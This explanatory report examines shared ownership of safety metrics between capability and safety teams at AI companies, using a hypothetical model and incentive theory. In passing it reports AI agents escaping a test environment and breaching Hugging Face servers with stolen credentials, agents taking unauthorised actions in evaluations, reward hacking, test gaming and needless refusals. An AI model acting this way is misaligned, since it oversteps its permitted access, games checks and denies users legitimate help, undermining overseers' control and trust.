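# Shared ownership of safety metrics by capability and safety teams in AI companies

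## What does it mean for capability and safety teams to share a safety metric?

Companies that build large AI models usually have capability teams, whose main job is to make a model more capable or to ship it, and safety teams, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. By default, managers tend to judge capability staff by test scores and launch dates, and safety staff by rates of harmful behaviour. Shared ownership of a safety metric means that the company judges both teams on the same safety number. A researcher improving a model's coding, for example, is also judged on how often the model helps someone do harm. AI companies publish little about how they judge their staff, so much of the argument over shared ownership borrows from economics, hazardous industries and software engineering.

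### From training to release

A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, describes how testers examine "snapshots" of the model from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and run evaluations in seven areas before release. Broadly, capability staff do the pretraining and much of the post-training. Safety staff write tests for harm, train the model to decline dangerous requests, and build classifiers, which are separate programs that block some exchanges. Their work overlaps, since post-training can make a model both more useful and safer.

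The two jobs compete for time and computing power. A two-week safety test at the end of the schedule delays the launch by two weeks, and chips running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time. The pressure seems to be growing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a 2026 memo that "release cycles have come down greatly" (quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint).

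They also conflict over refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a python process", meaning how to stop a running program. A model may refuse because of the word "kill". Stronger safety training can make such needless refusals more common, which annoys users and can lower capability scores. When outside testers ran Claude Fable 5 on a set of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, it refused about 35% of them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for the model, one of which counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic told users that month that keeping its safeguards robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives" while it improved them, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

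The trade-off can be severe within one finished model. In *OPIUM* (2026), adding a fixed signal to the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pushed it towards refusal. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 33% to 14%, but the share of tricky harmless requests that the model fully answered also fell, from 56% to 38%. The paper's own, finer method raised that share to 61% but lost nearly three-quarters of the safety gain.

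Across different models, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers (r = −0.03). Their paper, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 downloadable models. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and answered 0.3% of toxic ones unsafely, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.3% and 30%. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both below 1%, and Airavata, a model built for India, had rates of 41% and 12%. Most of these models are small and fairly old, but Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its much stronger Claude Opus 5 also combined high rates of harmless responses with few needless refusals. So the trade-off is probably strongest when someone has to change one rate quickly in a nearly finished model. A company with enough skill and time can keep both rates low, so it matters who has a reason to spend that time.

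### Metrics, targets and gates

A safety metric is a number meant to track how safe a model or a company's practice is, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers. It becomes a key performance indicator (KPI) when a company uses it to judge a team or a person. A target is the value somebody wants the metric to reach. A release gate is stricter than a target because a model must meet it before it ships, and good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure.

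Existing gates in AI mostly concern dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a deployment. OpenAI's policy, for instance, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", which someone still has to judge.

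Larch, a hypothetical model, is due for release in three weeks. In testing, it answers 40 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless requests that sound risky. It scores 71 out of 100 on a capability test. The company wants to cut the share of harmful requests the model answers from 4% to 2% or less, and its staff can think of three ways to do so.

| | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Capability score | Time needed |
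|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch today | 4% | 3% | 71 | none |
| Blunt fix: train it to refuse whatever sounds risky | 1.5% | 9% | 69 | 3 days |
| Careful fix: retrain it on better borderline examples | 1.5% | 3% | 71 | 6 weeks |
| Cosmetic fix: train it on near-copies of the test requests | 1% on the test, 4% in real use | 3% | 71 | 3 days |

The cosmetic fix is metric gaming because it improves the safety score without making the model safer. The usual defence is a held-out evaluation, a test the company withholds from the people who train the model so that they cannot tune it to the test.

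Gaming is one case of a wider problem called Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The simplest, the regressional form, can occur without bad faith. If a metric M equals the true goal G plus random noise, choosing the highest M tends to select favorable noise as well. If Larch's makers test ten versions, all with a true harmful-answer rate of 4%, and keep the best, the winner will show about 3%, assuming 1,000 requests per test and independent errors. In the extremal form, the link between metric and goal breaks at extreme values. For example, a model trained to give zero harmful answers may do so by refusing nearly everything.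 In the causal form, an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal, such as rewording the grading rules so that fewer answers count as harmful. In the adversarial form, people with their own aims respond to the incentive, as with the cosmetic fix. This form bears most directly on sharing, because a shared KPI gives a stake in the number to the people who can train the model to pass.

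### What "owning" a metric can mean

Ownership covers four separate jobs. Measuring means choosing the test, running it and reporting the result. Fixing means changing the model or its safeguards. Deciding on release means having the power to ship or wait. Bearing the consequences means losing something, such as a bonus, a promotion or a launch date, when the result is bad. People hurt by a harmful answer also bear consequences, but they have none of the other jobs. A company can give each job to a different person. People who argue over whether capability teams should "own" safety may agree more than they think, if one means fixing and the other means measuring. A company may also name one accountable owner, who must answer for a result no matter who does the work.

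Banks and many other large firms divide such jobs with a scheme called the three lines. The first line runs a risky activity and manages its risks, the second advises, monitors and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, independently checks both. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, put research leads and product managers in an AI company's first line. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests including the technical safety team in the second line, which would report to the board of directors while the research team reports to the chief executive. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the scheme, wrote in 2020 that a company may combine or separate the first- and second-line roles, but that managing risk remains part of the first. Its July 2026 revision keeps that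 core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. On this view, a capability team already owns the risk of its model, even if no metric measures that risk. In a 2015 survey, 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed the scheme, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

### Five arrangements

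Companies can distribute the four jobs in many ways. Five simple patterns cover most of the debate, and a real company might combine several.

| Arrangement | Measures | Fixes | Decides on release | Bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team alone owns the metric | Safety team | Safety team, as far as it can | Executives | Safety team |
| Both teams carry the same KPI | Usually the safety team | Both | Executives | Both |
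| Company-wide score feeds everyone's bonus | Safety team or central staff | Whoever chooses to | Executives | Everyone, a little |
| Capability team must stay within a limit | Safety team or outsiders | Capability team | The limit, unless someone can waive it | Capability team |
| Safety staff sit inside capability teams | Embedded safety staff | Embedded staff and their colleagues | Head of the capability team, or executives | Depends on who reviews whom |

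If the safety team alone owns the metric, Larch's 4% counts against only that team. The careful fix needs six weeks of retraining, and the capability team controls the training runs. The capability team's lead has good reason to refuse, because their own review depends on the score of 71 and the launch date. Safety staff can still add the blunt fix late and on their own, but the model will then refuse 9% of harmless requests.

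If both teams share the KPI, the capability lead also loses something at 4%. If the lead had known this six months earlier, the careful fix might be ready by now. But with three weeks left, a KPI that counts only harmful answers makes the blunt fix attractive to both teams. Economists call this the multitask problem, in which rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part. The company could also count needless refusals in the KPI, which would rule out the blunt fix but still allow the cosmetic one.

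A company-wide score gives each employee a much smaller stake. If an engineer can earn a $20,000 bonus, a tenth of which depends on a safety score, Larch's harmful answers can cost that engineer at most $2,000. A colleague who ignored the problem loses the same amount as one who spent a month working on it. This encourages free-riding, which means doing less because others share the reward or the blame. And because the bonus adds the safety score to other results, a strong launch can make up for a weak safety score, which isn't possible with a release gate.

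Under a limit, the capability team may ship Larch only after someone outside the team has measured harmful answers at 2% or below, on requests the team has never seen. If the rate is 4%, the launch waits. The capability team chooses the fix, and it has reason to avoid the blunt one, which lowers the capability score by two points and irritates many users. The cosmetic fix should fail, provided the test requests really were held out. Software engineers use a similar device called an error budget, an agreed amount of failure after which new releases stop. The limit's weakness is that someone may be able to waive it, or raise it to 4% for one launch.

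Embedding safety staff in a capability team helps mainly because they can find problems earlier. Two safety engineers who sit with Larch's post-training group might spot the problem in an early snapshot, five months before launch, when six weeks of retraining is easy to fit in. But embedding them does not determine who is accountable for the metric. If the capability lead also writes their performance reviews, the engineers best placed to report 4% depend on someone who wants to ship.

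Only the common KPI and the company-wide bonus are strictly shared ownership, because the company judges both kinds of team on the same safety metric only in those two arrangements. Changing reporting lines is a separate matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president in 2026. The merger determined whom safety staff answer to, but it did not by itself add a safety metric to any capability researcher's review. Two teams with different bosses can also have the same KPI.

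### The case for sharing, and the case against

The argument for sharing is that capability staff can do something about the problem, because they choose the training data, run the post-training and set the schedule. A safety team that finds Larch's 4% three weeks before launch can ask for a delay or add a filter. A capability lead who expects to answer for that figure can act months earlier, when a careful fix is easier. If capability staff gain nothing by making a model safer, the company is relying on their goodwill in the weeks when they are busiest.

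But Schuett quotes an old complaint about the three lines from two scholars of risk management, Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If Larch ships at 4% and hurts someone, each team can blame the other, since the safety team ran the tests and the capability team trained the model. Sharing may also make the measurement less reliable. A safety team that is responsible only for the accuracy of its tests has no reason to mind a bad result. Once its bonus depends on a low number, as the capability team's does, neither team gains by finding out that the true figure is high.

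## How do leading AI companies divide responsibility for safety today?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reorganised their safety work in 2026. OpenAI put its safety staff under the same executive as its researchers. Google moved a large group of risk assessors out of its AI division. Anthropic lent capability staff to safety and security projects and delayed a training run. Reports from Wired, Axios and the Associated Press describe management changes, headcounts and pauses, but mention no safety KPI, bonus or promotion rule for capability staff, so most of the public evidence concerns who reports to whom.

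### OpenAI's closed teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for far more capable AI, ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

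Leike's complaint supports reading these closures as a steady retreat from safety, but the three teams worked on broad, long-term questions. Another department, Safety Systems, was responsible for lowering a particular model's harmful-answer rate before launch. Johannes Heidecke led it from 2024, and its work covered alignment (making a model act as its developers intend), the reward rules OpenAI uses in training, and tests for dangerous abilities. If Larch were an OpenAI model, Heidecke would have been responsible for its 4%. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it lost a group with its own research agenda and a promised share of the chips, but it probably didn't change who was responsible for numbers of that kind.

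### The July 2026 merger

The next reorganisation did affect Safety Systems. Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who saw the memo to staff, reported that chief research officer Mark Chen had placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

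In his memo, Chen attributed the change to faster training and shorter release cycles, which he said had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to Wired, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument for embedding safety engineers in Larch's post-training group is much the same. OpenAI had a recent example in GPT-5.6, launched the same week, which OpenAI said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

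The Next Web cites unnamed critics of the merger who argue that safety staff inside a research department have less power to delay or block a product. The reporting line gives some support to this objection. Jain reports to Glaese and, according to aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen. So if Jain wants six more weeks and the head of a training run disagrees, Glaese or Chen can settle the dispute without anyone outside research hearing of it. But Glaese knows the safety side well, having run alignment before the merger. Gizmodo reviewed the many departures of safety leaders and found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to ship faster.

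If OpenAI judges Glaese on both research progress and safety results, the merger has given one executive a personal reason to weigh six weeks of retraining against a launch date. Supporters of shared metrics want every capability lead to have that reason. But a researcher two levels down may notice no difference. Wired reported titles and reporting lines, but not how OpenAI reviews or pays the people who hold those titles.

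### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

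In both accounts, separate senior people are now responsible for biological risk and for cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team for about five months, now has a narrower job studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The dispute is partly over whether these changes amount to disbanding the team.

Accounts also differ on where the new leaders work. The Financial Times placed them within existing teams, and TNW concluded that people in the teams that ship the product now decide whether a model is too dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, since a cyber lead who reports to the head of safety is still on the safety staff. If the statement is right, Jain is the natural person to hold accountable for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI has mainly divided measurement by subject. If the leads really work inside product teams, the arrangement is closer to embedding,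 and a lot depends on who writes their performance reviews.

There are reasons to split such a team. TNW points out that nobody may act on the warnings people file with a central risk team, and that its assessors may be far from the engineers who know the model best. But a split team can miss dangers that span subjects. If a model used hacking skills to obtain restricted biological data, for instance, the biology lead and the cyber lead could each assume the other was responsible.

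Within weeks of the change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Someone was therefore still measuring capabilities, and the results still affected development. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, according to TNW. The safety staff have much more power if Jain can stop a model on her own authority than if she can only advise Chen or Sam Altman, the chief executive, but the outcome in August would have looked the same from outside in either case.

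### An automatic pause, and three dismissals

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also introduced new monitoring tools, which Fortune (2026) reported should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, an automatic pause follows.

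This rule works like the limit in the Larch example. No one's bonus has to depend on it, and a high coding score can't make up for an open alert. But it applies while a model is running rather than at launch, as a release gate does, and it relies on staff being honest about what counts as resolved. With two minutes left and an expensive run at stake, some people will be tempted to close an alert they don't fully understand.

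OpenAI also brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they violated its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no more specific reason, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

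The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for firing him, though "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI monitorable. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

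Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and a researcher can be sincere about safety and still break a confidentiality rule. But the case shows how vulnerable the people who measure safety can be. By his own account, Korbak's work included talking to an outside evaluator about one of his employer's worst failures. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the policies, because colleagues who don't know exactly what was prohibited will probably avoid raising even permitted criticism. If capability and safety teams shared a metric, they would have even more reason to welcome that silence, since a bad result would count against both.

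### Google moves its assessors away from developers

In August 2026, Google began restructuring Google DeepMind, its main AI division, after model delays and several high-profile exits, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president.

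Later that month it emerged that Google would also move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation in early September. This puts the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses the risks of Gemini, Google's main AI model, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. It is only part of Google's safety staff, which also includes a vice president for AI safety and alignment.

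This team mainly does the measuring, one of the four jobs that make up ownership, and the move takes it further from the people who can fix what it finds. DIGITIMES reported concerns inside Google that the team would lose some of its independence and ability to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower-support organisation Blueprint for Free Speech, adds a fear about access.

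An assessor who works beside the developers can ask for an early snapshot of a model, or hear over lunch that a training run has gone strangely. The worry about access is that an assessor elsewhere in the company may have to send a request and wait. If that had happened with Larch, the 4% might have been discovered too late for the careful fix.

Google's decision to move its assessors from DeepMind, whose models they test, to global affairs could both help and hurt their independence. A DeepMind lead who wants to ship Gemini should find it harder to punish the assessors for a bad result. But global affairs wants governments to trust the models, and an alarming finding about biological weapons makes a lobbyist's work harder, particularly if governments are deciding how strictly to regulate the product. The 2025 risk-management profile for general-purpose AI suggested that a technical safety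 team might instead report to the board of directors.

Both objections are predictions, made before the move took effect. A Google assessor could confirm or refute them fairly easily by saying whether early versions of Gemini still arrive on time and whether anyone has held back a release because of the team's findings. For now, the public knows the new reporting line and a headcount, but not how Google judges the assessors or Gemini's developers.

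### Who answers for safety at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer has been accountable for the policy, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the version then in force, Kaplan and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the final decision on whether a model met the policy's conditions. So one of the people leading the company's research was also responsible for its main safety policy, much as Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI.

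In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy. The earlier version required the company to stop work on any model that crossed a set capability level, unless it was sure the model was safe. Semafor reported that the new version allows more flexible responses, and that a board member had argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning is understandable, and the company changed the rule openly, but the people it restrained were able to rewrite it.

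Anthropic has an unusual check on its executives, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing. The trust may be able to embarrass management or slow it down, but it would probably lose an open fight if the founders and staff agreed with each other. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to find out whether the company's power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

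### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

The closest thing to a safety target for capability staff resulted from security incidents at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity evaluations. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning.

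It also moved about 150 product engineers to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and pretraining researchers took on security and safeguard work. The engineers began moving in April, according to Fortune. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Axios reported that each reassigned team had to meet certain security "exit criteria" before returning to its previous role.

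Anthropic's engineers had to do the security work themselves and couldn't go back to building features until it met the standard, a restriction most engineers would feel. A missed KPI is less binding because good results elsewhere can make up for it. Of the five arrangements, this was a capability team working under a limit, although the limit applied to the team's feature work rather than to a model's release, as a release gate would.

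It also has the usual weakness that people who want their old jobs back have a reason to meet the criteria with as little effort as possible, so it matters whether somebody else checks their work. Axios doesn't say who checked it or what the exact criteria were, only that they concerned security, such as keeping a model inside its test environment. That is easier to check than whether a model's answers are harmful. Exit criteria for Larch's 4% would be harder to write, because the engineers could train on near-copies of the test.

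### The training delay and the 14-day wait

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than was then in place. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse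 improve.

Anthropic's delay works as a gate before pretraining, when a careful fix is cheapest. Most gates come at the end, after the company has spent the money and set a launch date. But the condition for passing this one is vague. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". "We" presumably means the executives, who also want the new model. It would be much harder for them to justify ignoring a published number that someone else measured.

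Sceptics have questioned how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to post-training anyway. The transfer of more than 100 people is some evidence against that, although pretraining researchers are easier to spare when there is no run to work on. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's post a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

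Yet the delay went further than some close observers expected. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, but a month later it did. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't panic. Sharma's question about a missed revenue target can't be answered until the company has a bad quarter.

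Amodei's essay also introduced an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The rule binds capability staff directly because it takes a tool away from them, and there is little room to dispute whether 14 days have passed. But the waiting period isn't a safety metric, because it measures time rather than anything about the model. The wait ends after two weeks even if the safety team found nothing because it was short of staff.

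Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders do some of the measuring. Amodei wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has started working with some. METR's researchers have reviewed internal data and interviewed staff there. Evaluators who don't receive bonuses from Anthropic have little reason to want favorable results, though the company still controls what they see.

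### Which arrangement fits each company?

Most of these cases fit one of the five arrangements fairly well, but the evidence for them varies. For three cases, it consists only of a reporting line and includes nothing about KPIs or pay.

| Case | What the evidence describes | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's merged research and safety department | Reporting line | Embedded safety staff |
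| OpenAI's separate leads for cyber and biological risk | Reporting line, disputed | Safety team alone, if they report to Jain; embedded staff, if they work inside product teams |
| OpenAI's 30-minute alerts | Rule that stops work | Limit on the capability team |
| Google's responsibility team | Reporting line | Safety team alone |
| Anthropic's reassigned engineers | Condition for returning to normal work | Limit on the capability team |
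| Anthropic's training delay | Executives' decision | Limit that executives set and judge |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Fixed waiting period | Limit on the capability team, counted in days |

The table includes neither of the two arrangements that count as strictly shared ownership, the common KPI and the company-wide bonus. The nearest known example at a large AI developer is Microsoft, which judges all its employees on security, though security is different from model behavior. Some companies do publish numerical limits. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a limit for release that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. (Larch, at 4%, would have passed.) But this limit applies to the model, and if the model missed it, an engineer at xAI could lose nothing personally.

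A company could also review its researchers partly on safety without anyone outside knowing, because companies seldom publish their review forms. A safety line would be easy to add to such a form, but managers could easily ignore it. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 may help a little, because US rules make listed companies disclose how they pay their top executives. If Amodei's bonus ever depends on a safety score, shareholders should be able to read about it, but they still wouldn't learn whether the same is true for the person who runs post-training.

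## What does incentive theory say about two teams answering for the same task?

Principal-agent theory studies how an employer can get good work out of someone whose effort it can't fully see. The employer sees only a number, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and has to decide how much pay should vary with it. An AI company would face this problem if it tied the pay of the person who runs post-training to a safety score. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the starting point for the theory of jobs with several parts, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom proved that, under their assumptions, an employer should never make two workers answer for the same task. Other economists have found conditions under which the opposite holds, and AI companies seem to meet some of them.

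### Measured and unmeasured work

Suppose the researcher who runs Larch's post-training has two safety tasks. One is to improve the model's score on the company's test of harmful requests. The other is to look for kinds of harm that no test covers yet. The company can measure only the first. The researcher spends t₁ hours on the first task and t₂ hours on the second. The company sees a score x = t₁ + noise and pays β + αx, where β is a fixed salary and α is the commission for each point of score.

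Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how tired the worker gets depends only on total hours. They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work, say 40 hours a week, without any commission. On a flat salary (α = 0), the researcher is equally happy with any split of the 40 hours and will follow a request to spend 25 on the test and 15 on exploring. With a commission on t₁, however small, each hour moved from exploring to the test earns α more and is no more tiring, so the researcher moves all 15 and t₂ falls to zero.

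The company therefore does better with a flat salary if the unmeasured task matters enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom first prove this for a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Their Proposition 2 concerns employees who produce output while also looking after an asset the employer owns, such as its equipment or reputation. If nobody can measure the upkeep, and doing both tasks is worth more than doing either alone, the best employment contract always pays a fixed wage.

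Strong commissions are much safer when the worker is an independent contractor who owns the asset, because neglecting it costs the contractor money. Fast-food chains of the time fit this pattern. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores and typically gave the managers of those stores no explicit incentives on profit or sales. Franchisees ran nearly identical restaurants and kept at least 90% of sales. An AI model and its reputation belong to the company, so the people who train it are more like the store managers, though any shares they hold in the company make them a little more like franchisees.

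Hours are rarely this interchangeable, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for milder cases. Let k describe how much harder work on one task makes the other, from k = 0 for tasks that don't affect each other to k = 1 for tasks that compete fully. If the two tasks are equally valuable and the measurement is exact, the best commission is (1 − k) times the value of the measured task. At k = 0.5 the company should pay out half that value, and at k = 1 it should pay no commission, which is the flat salary again. k can also be negative, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. A researcher who studies why Larch fails its test may learn things that make untested failures easier to find, whereas the cosmetic fix uses up time without teaching anyone anything. At k = −0.5, the best commission is one and a half times the task's value.

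An employer can encourage unmeasured work by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for work that competes with it. A company can't tie bonuses to harms that nobody measures, so only the second option is left. If bonuses for coding scores and launch dates are crowding out safety work, the company could shrink those bonuses instead of adding a shared safety KPI.

Rules can also partly replace incentive pay. In another part of the paper, the employer can forbid certain activities outright, such as private business in office hours. The harder the main job is to measure, the weaker the commission should be and the more the employer should forbid. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Anthropic's 14-day wait is roughly this kind of rule, although the capabilities research it delays, unlike private business, also benefits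 the employer.

The same problem occurs in the model itself. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats an AI system as the worker and its reward function as the contract, and warns that focusing single-mindedly on the measurable task may make the system worse at the unmeasurable one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. So a bonus for a low harmful-answer rate could draw the researcher towards the test, and the researcher could then train the model towards it too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating, and the cosmetic fix does much the same for Larch.

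### Why each task should have one owner

Holmstrom and Milgrom then ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. The workers can share a task, and an hour from either counts the same. Performance on each task is measured by one number, with independent noise, and the employer can pay either worker, or both, a commission on that number. The workers are jointly responsible for a task if both are paid on its number. Holmstrom and Milgrom show in Proposition 5 that joint responsibility is never optimal.

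The proof compares two ways of dividing ten equal tasks between two engineers. If they each do half of every task, each needs a commission on all ten, so the company pays twenty commissions. If each does five whole tasks instead, they work the same hours, so the commission rate that keeps them working doesn't change and every task gets as much attention as before. But each engineer's pay now depends on five noisy measurements instead of ten. People dislike unpredictable pay, so the company can keep them with a lower salary. The company gets the same work for less money, so the shared arrangement wasn't the best one.

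If Larch's true rate of harmful answers is 4% and the company tests 1,000 requests, luck alone will typically move the measured rate by about 0.62 percentage points (one standard deviation). With a bonus of $5,000 for each percentage point, that would move a team leader's pay by about $3,100. If the capability lead and the safety lead both have this bonus, the company has to compensate two people for bearing the same risk.

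This seems a fairly weak objection to sharing in an AI company. A researcher who owns a lot of company stock already sees much larger swings in wealth, and probably wants little compensation for a $3,100 one. A missed promotion would hurt more. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that measurement error can have a similar cost even if workers don't mind risk. Still, Proposition 5 depends on the expense of paying two people on one noisy number, not on blame-shifting. It also doesn't depend on free-riding on a team's output, which Holmstrom analysed in 1982, because the employer here can set each worker's commission on each task high enough to get the hours it wants.

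### Sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure

If each task has one owner, Propositions 6 and 7 imply that the employer should give one worker all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong commissions, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker commissions and a somewhat lighter workload. This holds even if the two workers are identical to begin with. A strong commission on an easily measured task would draw a worker away from any hard-to-measure task they also had, and separating the two kinds of task avoids this.

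The result sorts tasks by how easily they can be measured, not by subject, so it does not fully support the traditional arrangement, in which capability staff have strong incentives for benchmark scores and safety staff have steady salaries. The share of harmless requests that Larch refuses is probably about as easy to measure as its coding score, so under this theory the capability team could be the sole owner of that safety task. Safety staff would still look for dangers that nobody has thought of. A company should be wary of paying them much for each problem they find, according to the theory, because they would then look for the kinds of problem that are easiest to count.

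Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model of job design "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It assumes that tasks are small and that the employer can group them in any way. It also assumes that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in another, although comparing workers becomes useful when the same luck affects both. Workers in the model never rotate between jobs, and no task makes another easier. The most important caveat for AI is that "tasks like maintaining quality and producing output cannot always be separated".

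Training a model looks like such a case. The same data and training run affect both how well Larch writes code and how it handles harmful requests, so a company can't give coding ability to one team and harmlessness to another as if they were separate products.

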